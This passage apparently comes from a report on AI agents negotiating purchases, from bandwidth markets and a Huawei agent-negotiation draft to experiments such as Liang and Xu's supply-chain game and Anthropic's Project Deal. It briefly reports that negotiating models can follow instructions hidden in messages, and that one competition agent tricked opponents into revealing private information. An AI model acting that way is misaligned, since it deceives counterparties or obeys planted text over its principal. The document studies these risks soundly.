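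The glut was in long-distance capacity, while connections within cities were scarce. There were also too few pooling points, where a trader can join one carrier's line to another's, according to Channel Futures' *Trading Desk*. Without them, a cheap line between two cities may end a few streets from the buyer's data centre, where it is useless. An executive at the data-centre company Equinix told Capacity that trade in telephone minutes had done better because the routes and meeting points already existed. Band-X drew a similar lesson and, after closing several foreign offices, concentrated on voice minutes and wholesale internet capacity. Its business tripled in a year to nearly $50 million, Channel Futures reported.

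*Why have bandwidth trading markets not matured?*, a 2003 analysis by Ferreira, Mindel and McKnight, gives the most technical explanation. When two carriers agree a trade, other networks have to learn the new route, which could take too long for a fast-moving market. Carriers with links to many others would also find it hard to balance traffic across them. Ferreira and colleagues found that bandwidth prices fluctuated, but not enough to persuade most carriers that they needed a market to manage the risk.

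Others put more of the blame on Enron's choices. The subtitle of *Enron's Missed Opportunity* (Schwartz, 2003) attributes the disaster to the company's refusal to build a collaborative market. In *the unmaking of enron broadband*, Stan Hanks, the engineer who had suggested trading bandwidth at Enron, told Moss that the company moved about 200 people from its trading arm into its broadband unit before the market was ready. Hanks still believes the idea could have worked, though he may be reluctant to give up on it because it was his.

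Two decades later there was still no market where anyone could buy fixed-line bandwidth at any time for current or future use, according to *Risk Management and Historical Bandwidth Markets in US Telecommunications* (2023).

Agents would negotiate a separate deal for each line with little effort, whereas the traders of 2000 wanted to make every line alike so that nobody would need to negotiate. Buyers could then avoid the unpopular standard contract, since an agent can discuss each buyer's start date, route and penalties separately. But negotiation can't connect two networks that don't meet, and a market of individually negotiated deals produces no obvious reference price.

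### A proposal from Huawei

In *Dynamic Network-as-a-Service Life-Cycle Automation Using End-to-End Agent Negotiation*, Janz, Rahimi and Yu (2026) consider fixed contracts wrong for network-as-a-service, because some customers' needs and the operator's spare capacity change by the hour. Customers now order through a web portal, where a person fills in a form and waits days or weeks for a result. Janz and colleagues want the customer's agents and the operator's agents to negotiate the service in seconds and to keep renegotiating it while it runs.

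Their document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not adopted it. It was still in its first version in late August 2026 and expires on 10 December 2026 unless Janz and colleagues update it. They call it a direction for research and illustrate it with sketches of possible uses, not test results.

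To buy the 10-gigabit link, the customer's agent would monitor data from the company's applications to work out what they need from the network. It would write this as an "intent", which specifies the result and leaves the method to the operator. Here, the intent would be 10 gigabits per second between the two data centres for a month, with at least 99.9% availability.

Another of the customer's agents attaches an "intent wallet", a digitally signed mandate that the operator's software can check. It sets the most the agent can spend, the type of work, the minimum service level and how long the mandate is valid. For the link, it might allow up to $8,000 for copying data between the two sites, at 99.9% availability or better, until the end of the month.

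The operator's software then verifies the wallet before preparing a quote. It checks the signature, the expiry date, whether the customer has revoked the wallet, whether the agent presenting it is its rightful holder, and whether the request fits its terms. The operator therefore learns whether the agent has the authority to buy before reserving any fibre, whereas under the limits that Sber described, it would learn this only at payment.

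The operator's negotiating agent waits until then to check how much network capacity is free and return a quote. The customer's agent picks an option within its budget, and the system debits the wallet. The operator signs the agreement and issues an order, its network software sets up the connection, and the link goes live. If the setup fails after the debit, somebody has to refund the money, or the customer loses part of its budget without getting a connection.

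This sequence involves little haggling. The customer's agent chooses from a priced menu. It has more choice than Hyundai Card's agent had in the currency test, but no obvious way to counter a $7,200 offer with $6,600. Counter-offers play a larger part once the service is running.

The wallet also weakens the buyer's position, because it goes to the operator with the request and shows how much the agent may spend. An operator that can see the $8,000 has little reason to quote $7,000. The customer could put a lower figure in the wallet and issue a new one if necessary, or prove cryptographically that the wallet covers a given quote without revealing its limit. Even then, under the proposal, the prices a customer accepts and refuses become a record of how sensitive it is to price. If a customer has accepted $7,600 and refused $8,300, the operator knows roughly where its limit lies. Janz and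 colleagues recognise that this information is commercially sensitive and require controls on who may see it, but the operator itself gathers it.

### Pricing by scarcity

The operator's quote depends on how busy it expects its network to be. Software forecasts use from traffic measurements and assigns each resource to a scarcity band. The operator charges the basic price for a lightly used route. As use rises, it adds a modest surcharge, then a steep one, and it withdraws the offer when capacity has almost run out.

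The operator prices bandwidth, delay and availability separately, because one can be scarce while the others are plentiful. For example, the shortest route between two cities may be full even though longer ones are nearly empty. The table gives invented prices for the link in that case.

| Route | Bandwidth | Short delay | Availability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route, quiet | $4,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $7,000 |
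| Shortest route, busy | $4,000 | $3,500 | $1,000 | $8,500 |
| Longer route | $4,000 | $1,200 | $1,000 | $6,200 |

When the shortest route is busy, it costs more than the $8,000 in the wallet. A company that only copies files overnight can take the longer route, which is $800 cheaper than the shortest route even when the shortest route isn't busy. Taking the longer route also leaves the shortest one for somebody who needs it, such as a firm sending orders to a stock exchange. An agent that treated the link as a single product with one price would miss this saving.

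The scheme's weakness is that the customer cannot see how the operator allocates its capacity. The customer must trust the operator's claim that the shortest route is busy, and the operator earns $1,500 more by making that claim. Janz and colleagues leave open how to design scarcity prices that give customers the right incentives without revealing the allocation. Until that is solved, a customer's best protection is still a quote from another carrier.

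### What the language model may decide

Janz and colleagues divide the work among seven agents, each with a single responsibility. Two act for the customer and five for the operator. Language models make the judgements where several answers would be acceptable. They explain a quote, choose between options the customer can afford, and accept or refuse a counter-offer based on what the connection is for.

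A model can spend money or change a service only by issuing a command with fixed fields, such as the amount, the wallet and the service. Ordinary code can read these fields and refuse the command. Hard checks verify the wallet, block payments it cannot cover, remove options with no capacity, and reject changes that would take the service below its agreed level. If no model is available, fixed rules make every decision and the system keeps running.

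An acceptance is also a specific command in the record, which avoids the misread agreements in Albayaydh and Zhao's games. The checks would not make the model a good negotiator. If the model takes the quiet shortest route for $7,000 when the longer one would have been good enough at $6,200, every check still passes, but the customer wastes $800. Janz and colleagues acknowledge that the models can invent facts or follow instructions hidden in a message. Their main defence is to limit what a deceived model can lose to the amount the wallet permits.

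A wallet therefore needs a running total. Suppose the company buys the link for $7,200 and later agrees to a $500 improvement, which takes its spending to $7,700. If the operator proposes another $500 improvement, a wallet that checks only the new charge against the $8,000 limit will approve it. With a running total, the wallet will block the charge because it would bring spending to $8,200. The running total also protects against repeated messages and reissued agreements. If a second version of a contract arrives with a new number, the software must not treat it as a new purchase with another $8,000 to spend.

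The ledger is of little use unless it covers all of an agent's purchases. If four operators each kept their own, an agent could spend $8,000 with each. In the proposal, the customer's policy agent makes the debits, so one ledger could cover all four. Janz and colleagues warn that the ledger and the key used to sign wallets would be valuable targets for an attacker. They also leave open how a wallet should work when capacity passes through several operators on its way to the customer.

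### Renegotiating while the link is in use

After delivery, the operator's software continues to monitor the link and forecast whether it will meet its service level. If trouble seems likely, the operator's agent makes a counter-offer. It proposes a better grade for a service that must not slow down, or a cheaper and poorer grade for one whose owner cares more about cost. The customer's software checks the wallet and the service level, and then a model accepts or refuses. If it accepts, the operator changes the connection in place where possible, or sets up a replacement before removing the original. After the congestion clears, the service returns to its cheapest suitable grade through another offer.

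Janz and colleagues describe how a financial firm might use this. On a volatile morning, the firm raises the wallet's spending limit for the day, pays more for the connection that carries its orders, and moves a running backup to the lowest grade of service. In another example, the premium network costs more than a customer's wallet allows, so the customer starts on the ordinary network and switches to the premium one once the surcharge ends.

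Without a safeguard, a forecast that hovers around a threshold could set off an endless series of offers. Suppose the operator's software proposes a better grade whenever it expects a route to be more than 80% full, and the forecast alternates between 79% and 81% every minute. The two sides could then change the contract 1,440 times a day. Janz and colleagues would allow only one renegotiation of an agreement at a time and add a cooling-down period after each. Every new version would refer to the original so an auditor could follow the changes.

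These guards limit how often the parties renegotiate, but they do not settle who should pay. If an operator has sold a link with 99.9% availability, then forecasts a failure and offers a safer route for another $400, it is charging again for something it already owes the customer. The wallet check suggests that the customer would pay for such an improvement. In one of the sketches, an unrelated customer's traffic congests the route, and the agents reroute the connection and raise its grade to keep the delay within its limit. Under an ordinary contract, the operator would have to absorb the cost of those changes or pay the penalty. A sensible hard check on the customer's side would refuse any surcharge for performance that the existing contract covers.

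The role of people is also unsettled. Janz and colleagues describe renegotiation with no human involved, yet they recommend human review of decisions with significant operational consequences. Both are possible if the customer separates minor changes from major ones. A company might let the agent pay $100 more for an afternoon's bandwidth but have an engineer review any change that reroutes its payment system.

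Janz and colleagues argue that their scheme needs no new protocols, and they match each part to a published specification, from orders and quotes to setting up connections. However, they acknowledge that the wallets and agent communication protocols it depends on are still changing. The scheme also assumes that the operator can measure and adjust a connection automatically, a capability Enron announced in 1999. Operators now have far better tools for this, and Colt and Console Connect have already automated parts of quoting and ordering, but a buyer should still ask to see the measurements.

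### Dividing a mobile network

Researchers have tested agents on a narrower problem, dividing a mobile network into slices. Each slice is a share of the network reserved for one use, with its own guaranteed performance. A slice for video can tolerate delays that would be dangerous in one that controls factory machines. Capacity given to one slice is unavailable to the others.

An agent can easily agree to too small a share if it plans for the average. Suppose a slice has promised delays of no more than 10 milliseconds. With the share on offer, its delay is 6 milliseconds in nineteen periods out of twenty. In the twentieth a burst of traffic arrives faster than the network can send it, a queue forms, and the delay reaches 30 milliseconds. The average is

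(19 × 6 + 1 × 30) / 20 = 7.2 milliseconds

An agent that compares this average with the 10-millisecond limit will accept the share and may even offer to give up some of it. The slice will then exceed that limit in one period out of twenty, probably when its users are busiest.

*LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested a remedy in a simulation of 6G, the planned next generation of mobile networks. One agent represented a broadband slice with a delay limit of 50 milliseconds, and the other represented a time-critical slice with a limit of 10 milliseconds. The agents had to divide 100 megahertz of radio bandwidth and a fixed amount of computing power. The researchers ran 200 negotiations with each kind of agent, each lasting up to five rounds. A small language model with a billion parameters proposed one division at a time, and ordinary code then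 adjusted the proposal to fit the available capacity and the agent's requirements.

Before making a proposal, each agent ran a simulation of its own slice under many random radio conditions. The baseline agents used only the average delay from these runs. The others used a measure from finance called conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst outcomes:

CVaR = average delay in the cases beyond the chosen percentile

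In the small example, the CVaR beyond the 95th percentile is 30 milliseconds, so an agent using it would reject the share. Chergui and colleagues chose a far more extreme percentile, which counts only about the worst one in 100,000 cases. They also made the cautious agents aim for 80% of the delay limit, or 8 milliseconds for the time-critical slice, and treat the forecast as worse if the simulated delays varied widely. These agents gave up capacity only when they had a great deal to spare.

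The baseline agents broke the time-critical slice's limit 11 times, and the cautious ones never did. But the cautious agents saved less energy, mostly between 2% and 15%, while the baseline mostly saved between 26% and 30%. Taking the middle of each range, avoiding 11 failures in 200 meant giving up roughly two-thirds of the energy saving. An operator would gladly accept that for a slice that controls machinery, but perhaps not for one that carries television.

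The result supports the general point, but the baseline was easy to beat. In Chergui and colleagues' example settings, a baseline agent aimed for an expected delay between 95% and 100% of the limit. For the time-critical slice, this meant 9.5 to 10 milliseconds, which left almost no room for delays above the average. The cautious agents differed from the baseline in several ways, so the experiment does not establish how much of the improvement came from CVaR. An agent that planned for the average but aimed for 8 milliseconds might also have avoided many of the failures.

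The baseline's reported 99.999th-percentile delay of 7.4 milliseconds for the time-critical slice is hard to reconcile with the other results. No more than one case in 100,000 should have been slower, yet the slice exceeded 10 milliseconds 11 times in 200 negotiations. Chergui and colleagues attribute the failures to the remaining 5% of cases, which would make sense if 7.4 were the 95th percentile. Despite their perfect record, the cautious agents may still fail occasionally, since a system that fails 1.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 200 attempts without a failure. The simulation also included only mild variation, with radio efficiency spread evenly between 5 and 7 units and no broken equipment or severed cables, and an agent cannot prepare for rare events that its simulation leaves out.

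### Early offers and long memories

Negotiators also tend to stay too close to the first number they encounter, which psychologists call anchoring. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025), another paper from largely the same team, examines agents that always start from a fixed rule-of-thumb division of the network. These agents can settle near their starting point even when the slices don't need all that capacity. The remedy is to draw the starting point at random from a range with fixed bounds, so that the agents explore divisions they would not otherwise consider.

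With random starting points, the agents doubled the energy savings across the system, to a peak of 25%, and stayed within the delay limits. They did this by using up the slack between the actual delay and the limit, but the tail-risk experiment supports keeping such slack. The two findings are compatible because a slice can have more slack than it needs for safety. However, an operator that adopted random starting points without checking the worst cases might lose its safety margin.

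The tutorial also covers negotiations between an agent for the radio network and one for the nearby computers that process its data. The agents shared a memory of previous negotiations. Old entries gradually lost weight, and failures received extra weight so that the agents would not repeat them. Their delay was about a fifth that of agents without memory, and they saved roughly 40% more energy.

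Random opening prices would help less when buying the link. They vary the agent's own opening price, while a buyer is more likely to need protection from the operator's opening price. If the operator opens at $10,000, a buyer's agent that starts at a random price between $4,800 and $5,200 still has to decide how seriously to take the $10,000.

### A marketplace on a working network

*Agoran* (Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues, 2025) went beyond simulation by running its agents on a private 5G test network, using realistic records of how radio conditions change for moving vehicles. Each customer of the network explains its needs in ordinary language to its own broker agent. An optimisation program then uses these needs to produce three possible ways to divide the network, in each of which no customer could do better without another doing worse. The agents discuss the options with a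 mediator and choose one, which the network puts into effect.

Three groups of agents govern the marketplace. One looks up the relevant regulations and contract clauses, and another monitors the network. The third acts as a court, scoring each message for trustworthiness and issuing warnings, fines or credits. The aim is to catch both invented facts and deliberate manipulation.

The agents reached agreement in a single round. Compared with a fixed division of the network, they raised the broadband slices' throughput by 37%, cut the time-critical slices' delay by 73%, and used 8.3% less radio capacity. In their abstract, Chatzistefanidis and colleagues describe the throughput and delay figures as negotiated levels, so they may reflect what the agents agreed to, which could differ slightly from what users received.

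A fixed division of bandwidth cannot respond when a car drives behind a building, so almost any system that adjusts the shares should beat it. The gains therefore reflect both adjusting and negotiating. Researchers could separate the two by letting the optimisation program choose one of its three options by a simple rule, without discussion. If that did nearly as well, negotiation between the language models would be adding little capacity.

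A small model was enough for the agents. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model for five minutes on 100 dialogues written by GPT-4, and it reached about 80% of the decision quality of the much larger GPT-4.1. It reached a deal in 1.3 seconds, which is fast enough to renegotiate a slice as traffic changes. But that is far too slow to react to a 10-millisecond delay as it happens, so the agents have to agree on a safe share beforehand.

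### When the agents have different owners

In both Chergui experiments, the agents divide the resources of a single network. They can share a memory of past negotiations and honestly report their confidence in their forecasts, because the operator benefits when they find a better division. Total energy saved is a reasonable measure of success if one company pays for the electricity and is also responsible for the delays.

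If the operator selling the 10-gigabit link saves energy by running it closer to its limit, the operator keeps the money while the buyer suffers the delays. A saving that looks like an efficient compromise inside one company may simply leave the buyer worse off when two companies are involved. The buyer therefore needs to include the worst-case delay in the contract, with a penalty large enough that the operator also prefers to avoid it.

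Agents also have more to lose by being honest. If an agent tells another agent in the same network that it could tolerate a longer route, the other agent can take the short one. If it tells a seller, it may also reveal how little it would lose by waiting. The seller, in turn, has reason to exaggerate how scarce its capacity is. Agoran is closer to this situation, since each customer has a separate agent and the marketplace is designed on the assumption that some of them will misbehave. But its court can fine customers only if they accept its authority, and they would have less reason to accept it if the operator selling the capacity also ran the court. BNY's trade with Microsoft raised the same concern.

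The main results of these experiments concern capacity, delay and energy, not the price one company pays another. When bandwidth has a price, the buyer has to pay for any safety margin. Suppose the company's traffic averages 4 gigabits per second but reaches 9 for a few minutes a day, and the operator offers 5 gigabits for $4,500 or 10 for $7,200. The larger link costs $2,700 more and makes no difference for most of the month. Whether it is worth buying depends on how much the congestion would cost the company, which its agent has to estimate from the company's own records. The operator is a poor source of advice because it earns more from the larger link.

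## How well do language models bargain?

A company can judge a negotiating agent by how often it reaches a deal, how much of the possible surplus its deals produce, who gets that surplus, and how long the talks take. Doing better on one measure can mean doing worse on another. An agent that accepts every opening offer will always reach a deal quickly, but the company may gain almost nothing.

At any price between $6,000 and $9,000, the buyer and seller of the 10-gigabit link together gain the full $3,000 surplus. But if the agents also negotiate the route, they can lose part of the possible gain by agreeing on a more expensive route than the buyer needs.

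### Why good deals sometimes fail

Even ideal bargainers would miss some good deals, because neither side knows the other's price limit. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this for a buyer and a seller whose limits are independent and may lie anywhere in two overlapping ranges, so neither can be sure a deal is possible. If both can walk away, both pursue their own interests and no outsider subsidises them, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer's maximum exceeds the seller's minimum.

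Each side can gain by misstating its limit. Suppose a buyer will pay at most $9,000, an operator will accept no less than $6,000, and a neutral computer sets the price halfway between the limits they report. If both are honest, the price is $7,500. If the buyer instead claims a maximum of $8,000, it pays only $7,000. The operator has the same reason to overstate its minimum. When the true limits are close together, these exaggerations can leave no price that satisfies both reported limits, and the deal fails.

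The computer could remove the temptation to lie by charging the buyer the operator's stated minimum, $6,000, and paying the operator the buyer's stated maximum, $9,000. Neither side's report would then affect its own price, so neither would gain by lying. But somebody would have to supply the $3,000 difference. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no cleverer scheme avoids the shortfall.

Suppose each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $5,000 to $10,000. Under the best possible procedure, the two trade only if the buyer's maximum exceeds the operator's minimum by at least $1,250. The $3,000 zone in the example is wide enough. But a buyer with a maximum of $8,000 and an operator with a minimum of $7,000 would fail to agree, although each would have gained $500 at a price of $7,500. The procedure misses about 44% of the worthwhile deals, but it loses only about 16% of the total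 surplus because the missed deals are the least valuable ones.

An agent that faces this kind of uncertainty and always reaches agreement may therefore be giving away its principal's share to get deals. The theorem matters less if both sides know that a deal is possible. If both know that the buyer would pay at least $8,000 and the operator would accept $7,000, a fixed price of $7,500 always works. Trading a Treasury bill comes close to this case, since either side can trade with somebody else at nearly the going price.

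### A supply-chain game

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) compared language models with a theoretical benchmark in a simple supply chain. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Demand averages either 80 units or 40. Only the buyer knows which, and the seller considers the two equally likely. The buyer and seller have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and can send messages with their offers. If they fail to agree, neither earns anything.

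The quantity ordered determines the total surplus, and the payment determines how the two sides split it. An extra unit costs $30 to make and brings in $60 if it sells, so it is worth making if it has at least an even chance of selling. The best order therefore equals average demand. It gives the two sides about $2,160 to share when demand is high and $960 when demand is low. An order of 60 units would be a poor compromise, realising about 83% of that surplus when demand is high and 62% when it is low.

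A profitable deal always exists in this game and both sides know it, so the theorem does not explain a failure to agree. The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can against the other and draws the right conclusions from the other's offers. If the buyer opens, its offer reveals its demand, and the seller accepts in the first round. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts immediately, while a low-demand buyer makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts in round two. In equilibrium, a deal takes 1.25 rounds on average.

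Liang and Xu tested nine models, with a strong, a middling and a weak one from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen. The prompts explained the game, including the profit formulas, but suggested no strategy. The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations, but the main results come from 2,160 in which a model bargained with a copy of itself.

| | Deals reached | Surplus realised | Average rounds | Surplus left after cost of delay | Deals at a loss to one side |
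|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | 100.0% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Middle models | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All nine | 98.9% | 95.4% | 2.98 | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Benchmark | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.25 | 96.4% | None |

The models almost always reached a deal, usually for nearly the right quantity. Poor terms in otherwise sound deals account for 2.9 of the 4.6 percentage points of surplus the models did not realise, failed talks for 1.1 and loss-making deals for 0.6.

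That last figure understates the danger to a principal, because one side's loss is largely the other's gain. If the buyer's agent paid $9,500 for the link, the combined surplus would still be $3,000, but the buyer would be $500 worse off than with no deal. In the supply-chain game, agents were instructed to reject any loss-making contract, but 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20.0% of the smallest Qwen model's ended in one. These were the only two models without a built-in ability to reason through a problem before answering. The rate for Google's weakest model, which had this ability, was 2.9%.

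### What the extra rounds cost

Liang and Xu gave each side a discount factor, the fraction of a deal's value that survives each extra round. At 0.9, a profit of $1,000 in the first round is worth $900 in the second and $810 in the third. Compared with the benchmark, the models' average number of rounds would cost them

share lost = 1 − 0.9^(2.98 − 1.25) = 1 − 0.9^1.73 ≈ 17%

For the link, that is about $500 of the $3,000. But the average of 2.98 rounds includes negotiations with less patient agents, which settled sooner. When both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, they took 3.39 rounds, for a loss of about 20%. For a discount factor of 0.7, Liang and Xu calculate a loss of about 48%.

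The strongest models found better quantities than the weakest ones but took half a round longer, so the two groups ended up with almost the same surplus once it was discounted for delay. Google's weakest model did best of the nine on discounted surplus, keeping 79.3%. Alibaba's strongest, Qwen3-Max, came last with 50.8%, although it realised 98.7% before discounting.

Agents can exchange offers in seconds, so a loss of 10% a round is unrealistic unless something else slows them down. Liang and Xu therefore treat the discounted figures as a stress test. Delay does cost money if each round must wait for something slower, such as an employee's approval. The link produces $100 of surplus a day over a thirty-day month. If the end date is fixed and each round takes a day, 1.73 extra rounds cost about $173. A company that wants a person to check the result would do better to have them check it once,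 at the end.

Liang and Xu attribute the extra rounds to the sellers' opening offers. Sellers that moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the midpoint between high and low demand, instead of making an offer that would lead the buyer to reveal its demand. This can only be part of the explanation, because negotiations that the buyer opened took just as long (2.97 rounds), even though those buyers proposed nearly the right quantities from the start. The agents presumably spent most of those rounds haggling over the payment.

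### Finding the better trade

The test of rationality by Albayaydh and Zhao gives a less flattering picture of how well models create surplus, though it used two small Llama models. In their game, where each of two agents prefers a different good, an even split yields 300 points and the best trade 400. If the agent that prefers A gets x units of A and y of B, the total is

points = 300 + (x − y)

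The agents therefore do better than an even split only if that agent ends up with more A than B. Any division that gives it equal amounts of A and B yields 75% of the possible points.

In free conversation, the smaller model's successful deals realised 75.3% of the best trade's value and the larger model's 76.1%, so both had found almost none of the extra 100 points available beyond an even split. When Albayaydh and Zhao required a fixed message format, the larger model's figure rose to 83.5%, about a third of the way from the even split to the best trade, while the smaller model's barely changed. Software that checked each message against the rules made the results more consistent but did little to help the larger model find better trades.

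They also ran a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder's best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. The strongest bidder valued the item at 90, and its rivals at 65 and 40. The larger model bid 90 in all 30 trials, while the smaller one did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100.

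Both models won every auction, so comparing outcomes alone would show no difference between them. But bidding 100 for an item worth 90 was a mistake, even though it lost no money here. Against a rival willing to pay 97, the model that bid 100 would have won the item and paid 97 for it. A company that tests its agent only against easy opponents can miss such errors.

### Who gets the surplus

In Liang and Xu's game, the split of the surplus depended heavily on which models were bargaining. The table shows the buyer's share when each provider's strongest model bargained with the others and with itself. The 59.1% follows from Liang and Xu's other figures, though they do not state it directly.

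| Buyer's model | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

If the same shares applied to the link, a GPT-5.2 buyer would pay about $7,860 to a GPT-5.2 seller and $7,010 to a Qwen3-Max seller. The buyer's limit and instructions are the same in both cases.

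Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest model in negotiations between different providers' models, because it averaged 66.7% of the surplus as a buyer. But that average includes negotiations with Qwen3-Max, by far the weakest seller. Qwen3-Max's own average as a buyer doesn't, because these matches never pair a model with itself. Against the same seller, Qwen3-Max always did a little better as a buyer than Gemini-3-Pro. The results suggest that a model can be good in one role and poor in the other, so a company that both buys and sells should test each role separately.

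When two models from the same provider bargained, the stronger one did better. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 selling to GPT-5.2. Strong models did not always do well against models from other providers, since Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% of the surplus as a seller.

The agents' announced patience affected the split more than which model either side used. Buyers got 40.2% when the seller was much more patient and 70.9% when the buyer was. In theory, these shares should have been 13% and 91%, so the models' deals were closer to an even split.

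Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share to patience, but the four factors in their calculation together explain only about 15% of the total variation. The rest comes from chance and from factors the calculation leaves out, including the provider. A company that uses such an agent once could get a split far from the average.

A company can also prompt its agent to act more or less patient than the company really is. On average, five of the nine models did better as buyers when the prompt understated their patience, while sellers generally did best with the true figure. These results held when the losses from delay were small, but the advice for sellers changed when the losses were larger. Each agent also knew the other's discount factor, which a real counterparty would rarely disclose.

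### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each employee had $100 to spend. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel for a week, without asking anyone for approval.

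Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Anthropic told the employees about this difference, and which market would count, only after they had completed a survey. The real market was one of the all-Opus ones, and the employees exchanged the goods its agents had traded. Those agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each.

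The comparison between the models therefore comes mainly from simulated deals, though the items and the owners' wishes were real. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap is more than a tenth of the average price of $20.05. Participants also completed about two more deals when they had Opus. In one case, the same broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

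Some price comparisons in the study are less reliable than others. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55. Anthropic estimated a gap of only $2.45 for the same item, so the Haiku buyers probably bought more expensive items as well as bargaining less well.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a moderate preference for Opus. The finding is still worrying because participants saw their results from all four markets side by side, whereas a company normally sees only the deal its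 own agent made.

Anthropic sells both models, so it benefits from the finding that the stronger one is worth having. But the result fits Liang and Xu's comparison of GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) also reports wide differences in skill between agents in consumer markets.

The number of deals is also a poor measure of how much the participants gained. One agent bought its principal the exact snowboard he already owned, because it had not learned from the interview what he had. The seller may have been pleased, but the purchase may have created little or no surplus. A purchasing agent without access to its company's inventory could similarly buy a hundred tonnes of a reagent the company already has.

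### Warm agents and ruthless ones

Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not get significantly better prices in Project Deal. Their items sold for about $6 more, but mainly because they had started with higher asking prices. In a much larger competition, however, agents' instructions mattered a lot.

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited people to write prompts for negotiating agents, then had the agents bargain with one another. The final count was more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). The agents haggled over the price of a chair and negotiated several terms in both a lease and a job offer. Vaccaro and colleagues scored the agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the total value they created, the number of turns they took, and how their counterparts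 felt about the negotiation.

Another language model rated each prompt for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs. Warm agents reached more deals in all kinds of negotiation and left a better impression. In the lease and job offer negotiations, they also created more value and earned more for themselves. But when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones. Dominant agents, which pushed harder for their own interests, earned more in the deals they reached.

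These findings are compatible because a failed negotiation earns nothing. Suppose a warm agent buys the link in 95% of its attempts and gets 45% of the surplus when it does, while a ruthless one succeeds 70% of the time and gets 55%. Their average gains are

warm: 0.95 × 0.45 × $3,000 ≈ $1,280

ruthless: 0.70 × 0.55 × $3,000 = $1,155

The ruthless agent signs better contracts, but the warm one earns more overall. The ruthless agent would have to close about 78% of its deals to earn more than the warm one.

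One entrant, "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to win by ruthless tactics, and other agents often walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" combined warmth with dominance, building rapport and then using what it learned to get as much as possible. MIT Sloan reports that it did well on deals, value and the impression it left. The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared for every negotiation by working out its goals, how much each issue mattered and when it should walk away. Another agent was especially good at claiming value because it tricked its opponents into revealing private information.

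The competition does not prove that adding friendly words to a prompt will improve its results. Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth at random, so the warm prompts may also have been better in other ways. According to their 2025 preprint, every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, the model that made the most loss-making deals in Liang and Xu's tests. Its tendency to walk away from ruthless opponents may not carry over to other models, let alone to a program that calculates its offers by formula.

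Liang and Xu repeated their main experiment without messages, so the agents exchanged only numbers. The agreement rate fell only from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the realised surplus fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. The differences between providers persisted. Conversation helped a little in that game, but the agents bargained mostly through their offers.

In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, told Walsh about another limit. A party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however badly the other side behaves. For example, a fertiliser plant about to run out of reagent may have to put up with a rude supplier, whereas a buyer with three other quotes for a network link can go to another seller.

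### From games to commercial contracts

None of these experiments observed professional traders negotiating repeatedly with their companies' money. The results apply best to real deals where they depend on arithmetic, such as whether an agent can tell that a contract loses money. They are less reliable for predicting the prices that two experienced firms would agree on.

Small differences in skill cost more when the stakes are larger. In Liang and Xu's GPT comparison, changing which side had the stronger model moved the buyer's share by about 17 percentage points. That shift would be worth about $510 on the link, and about $2,700 on PhosAgro's $323,000 purchase of reagent if the bargaining zone was 5% of the price. A company would readily pay for a better model to gain that much, but so would its supplier, and most of the advantage would cancel out once both had upgraded. If the good has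 a reference price, using it would be a cheaper way to limit the damage from a weak agent. The second-hand goods in Project Deal had no reference price, and the link doesn't have one either.

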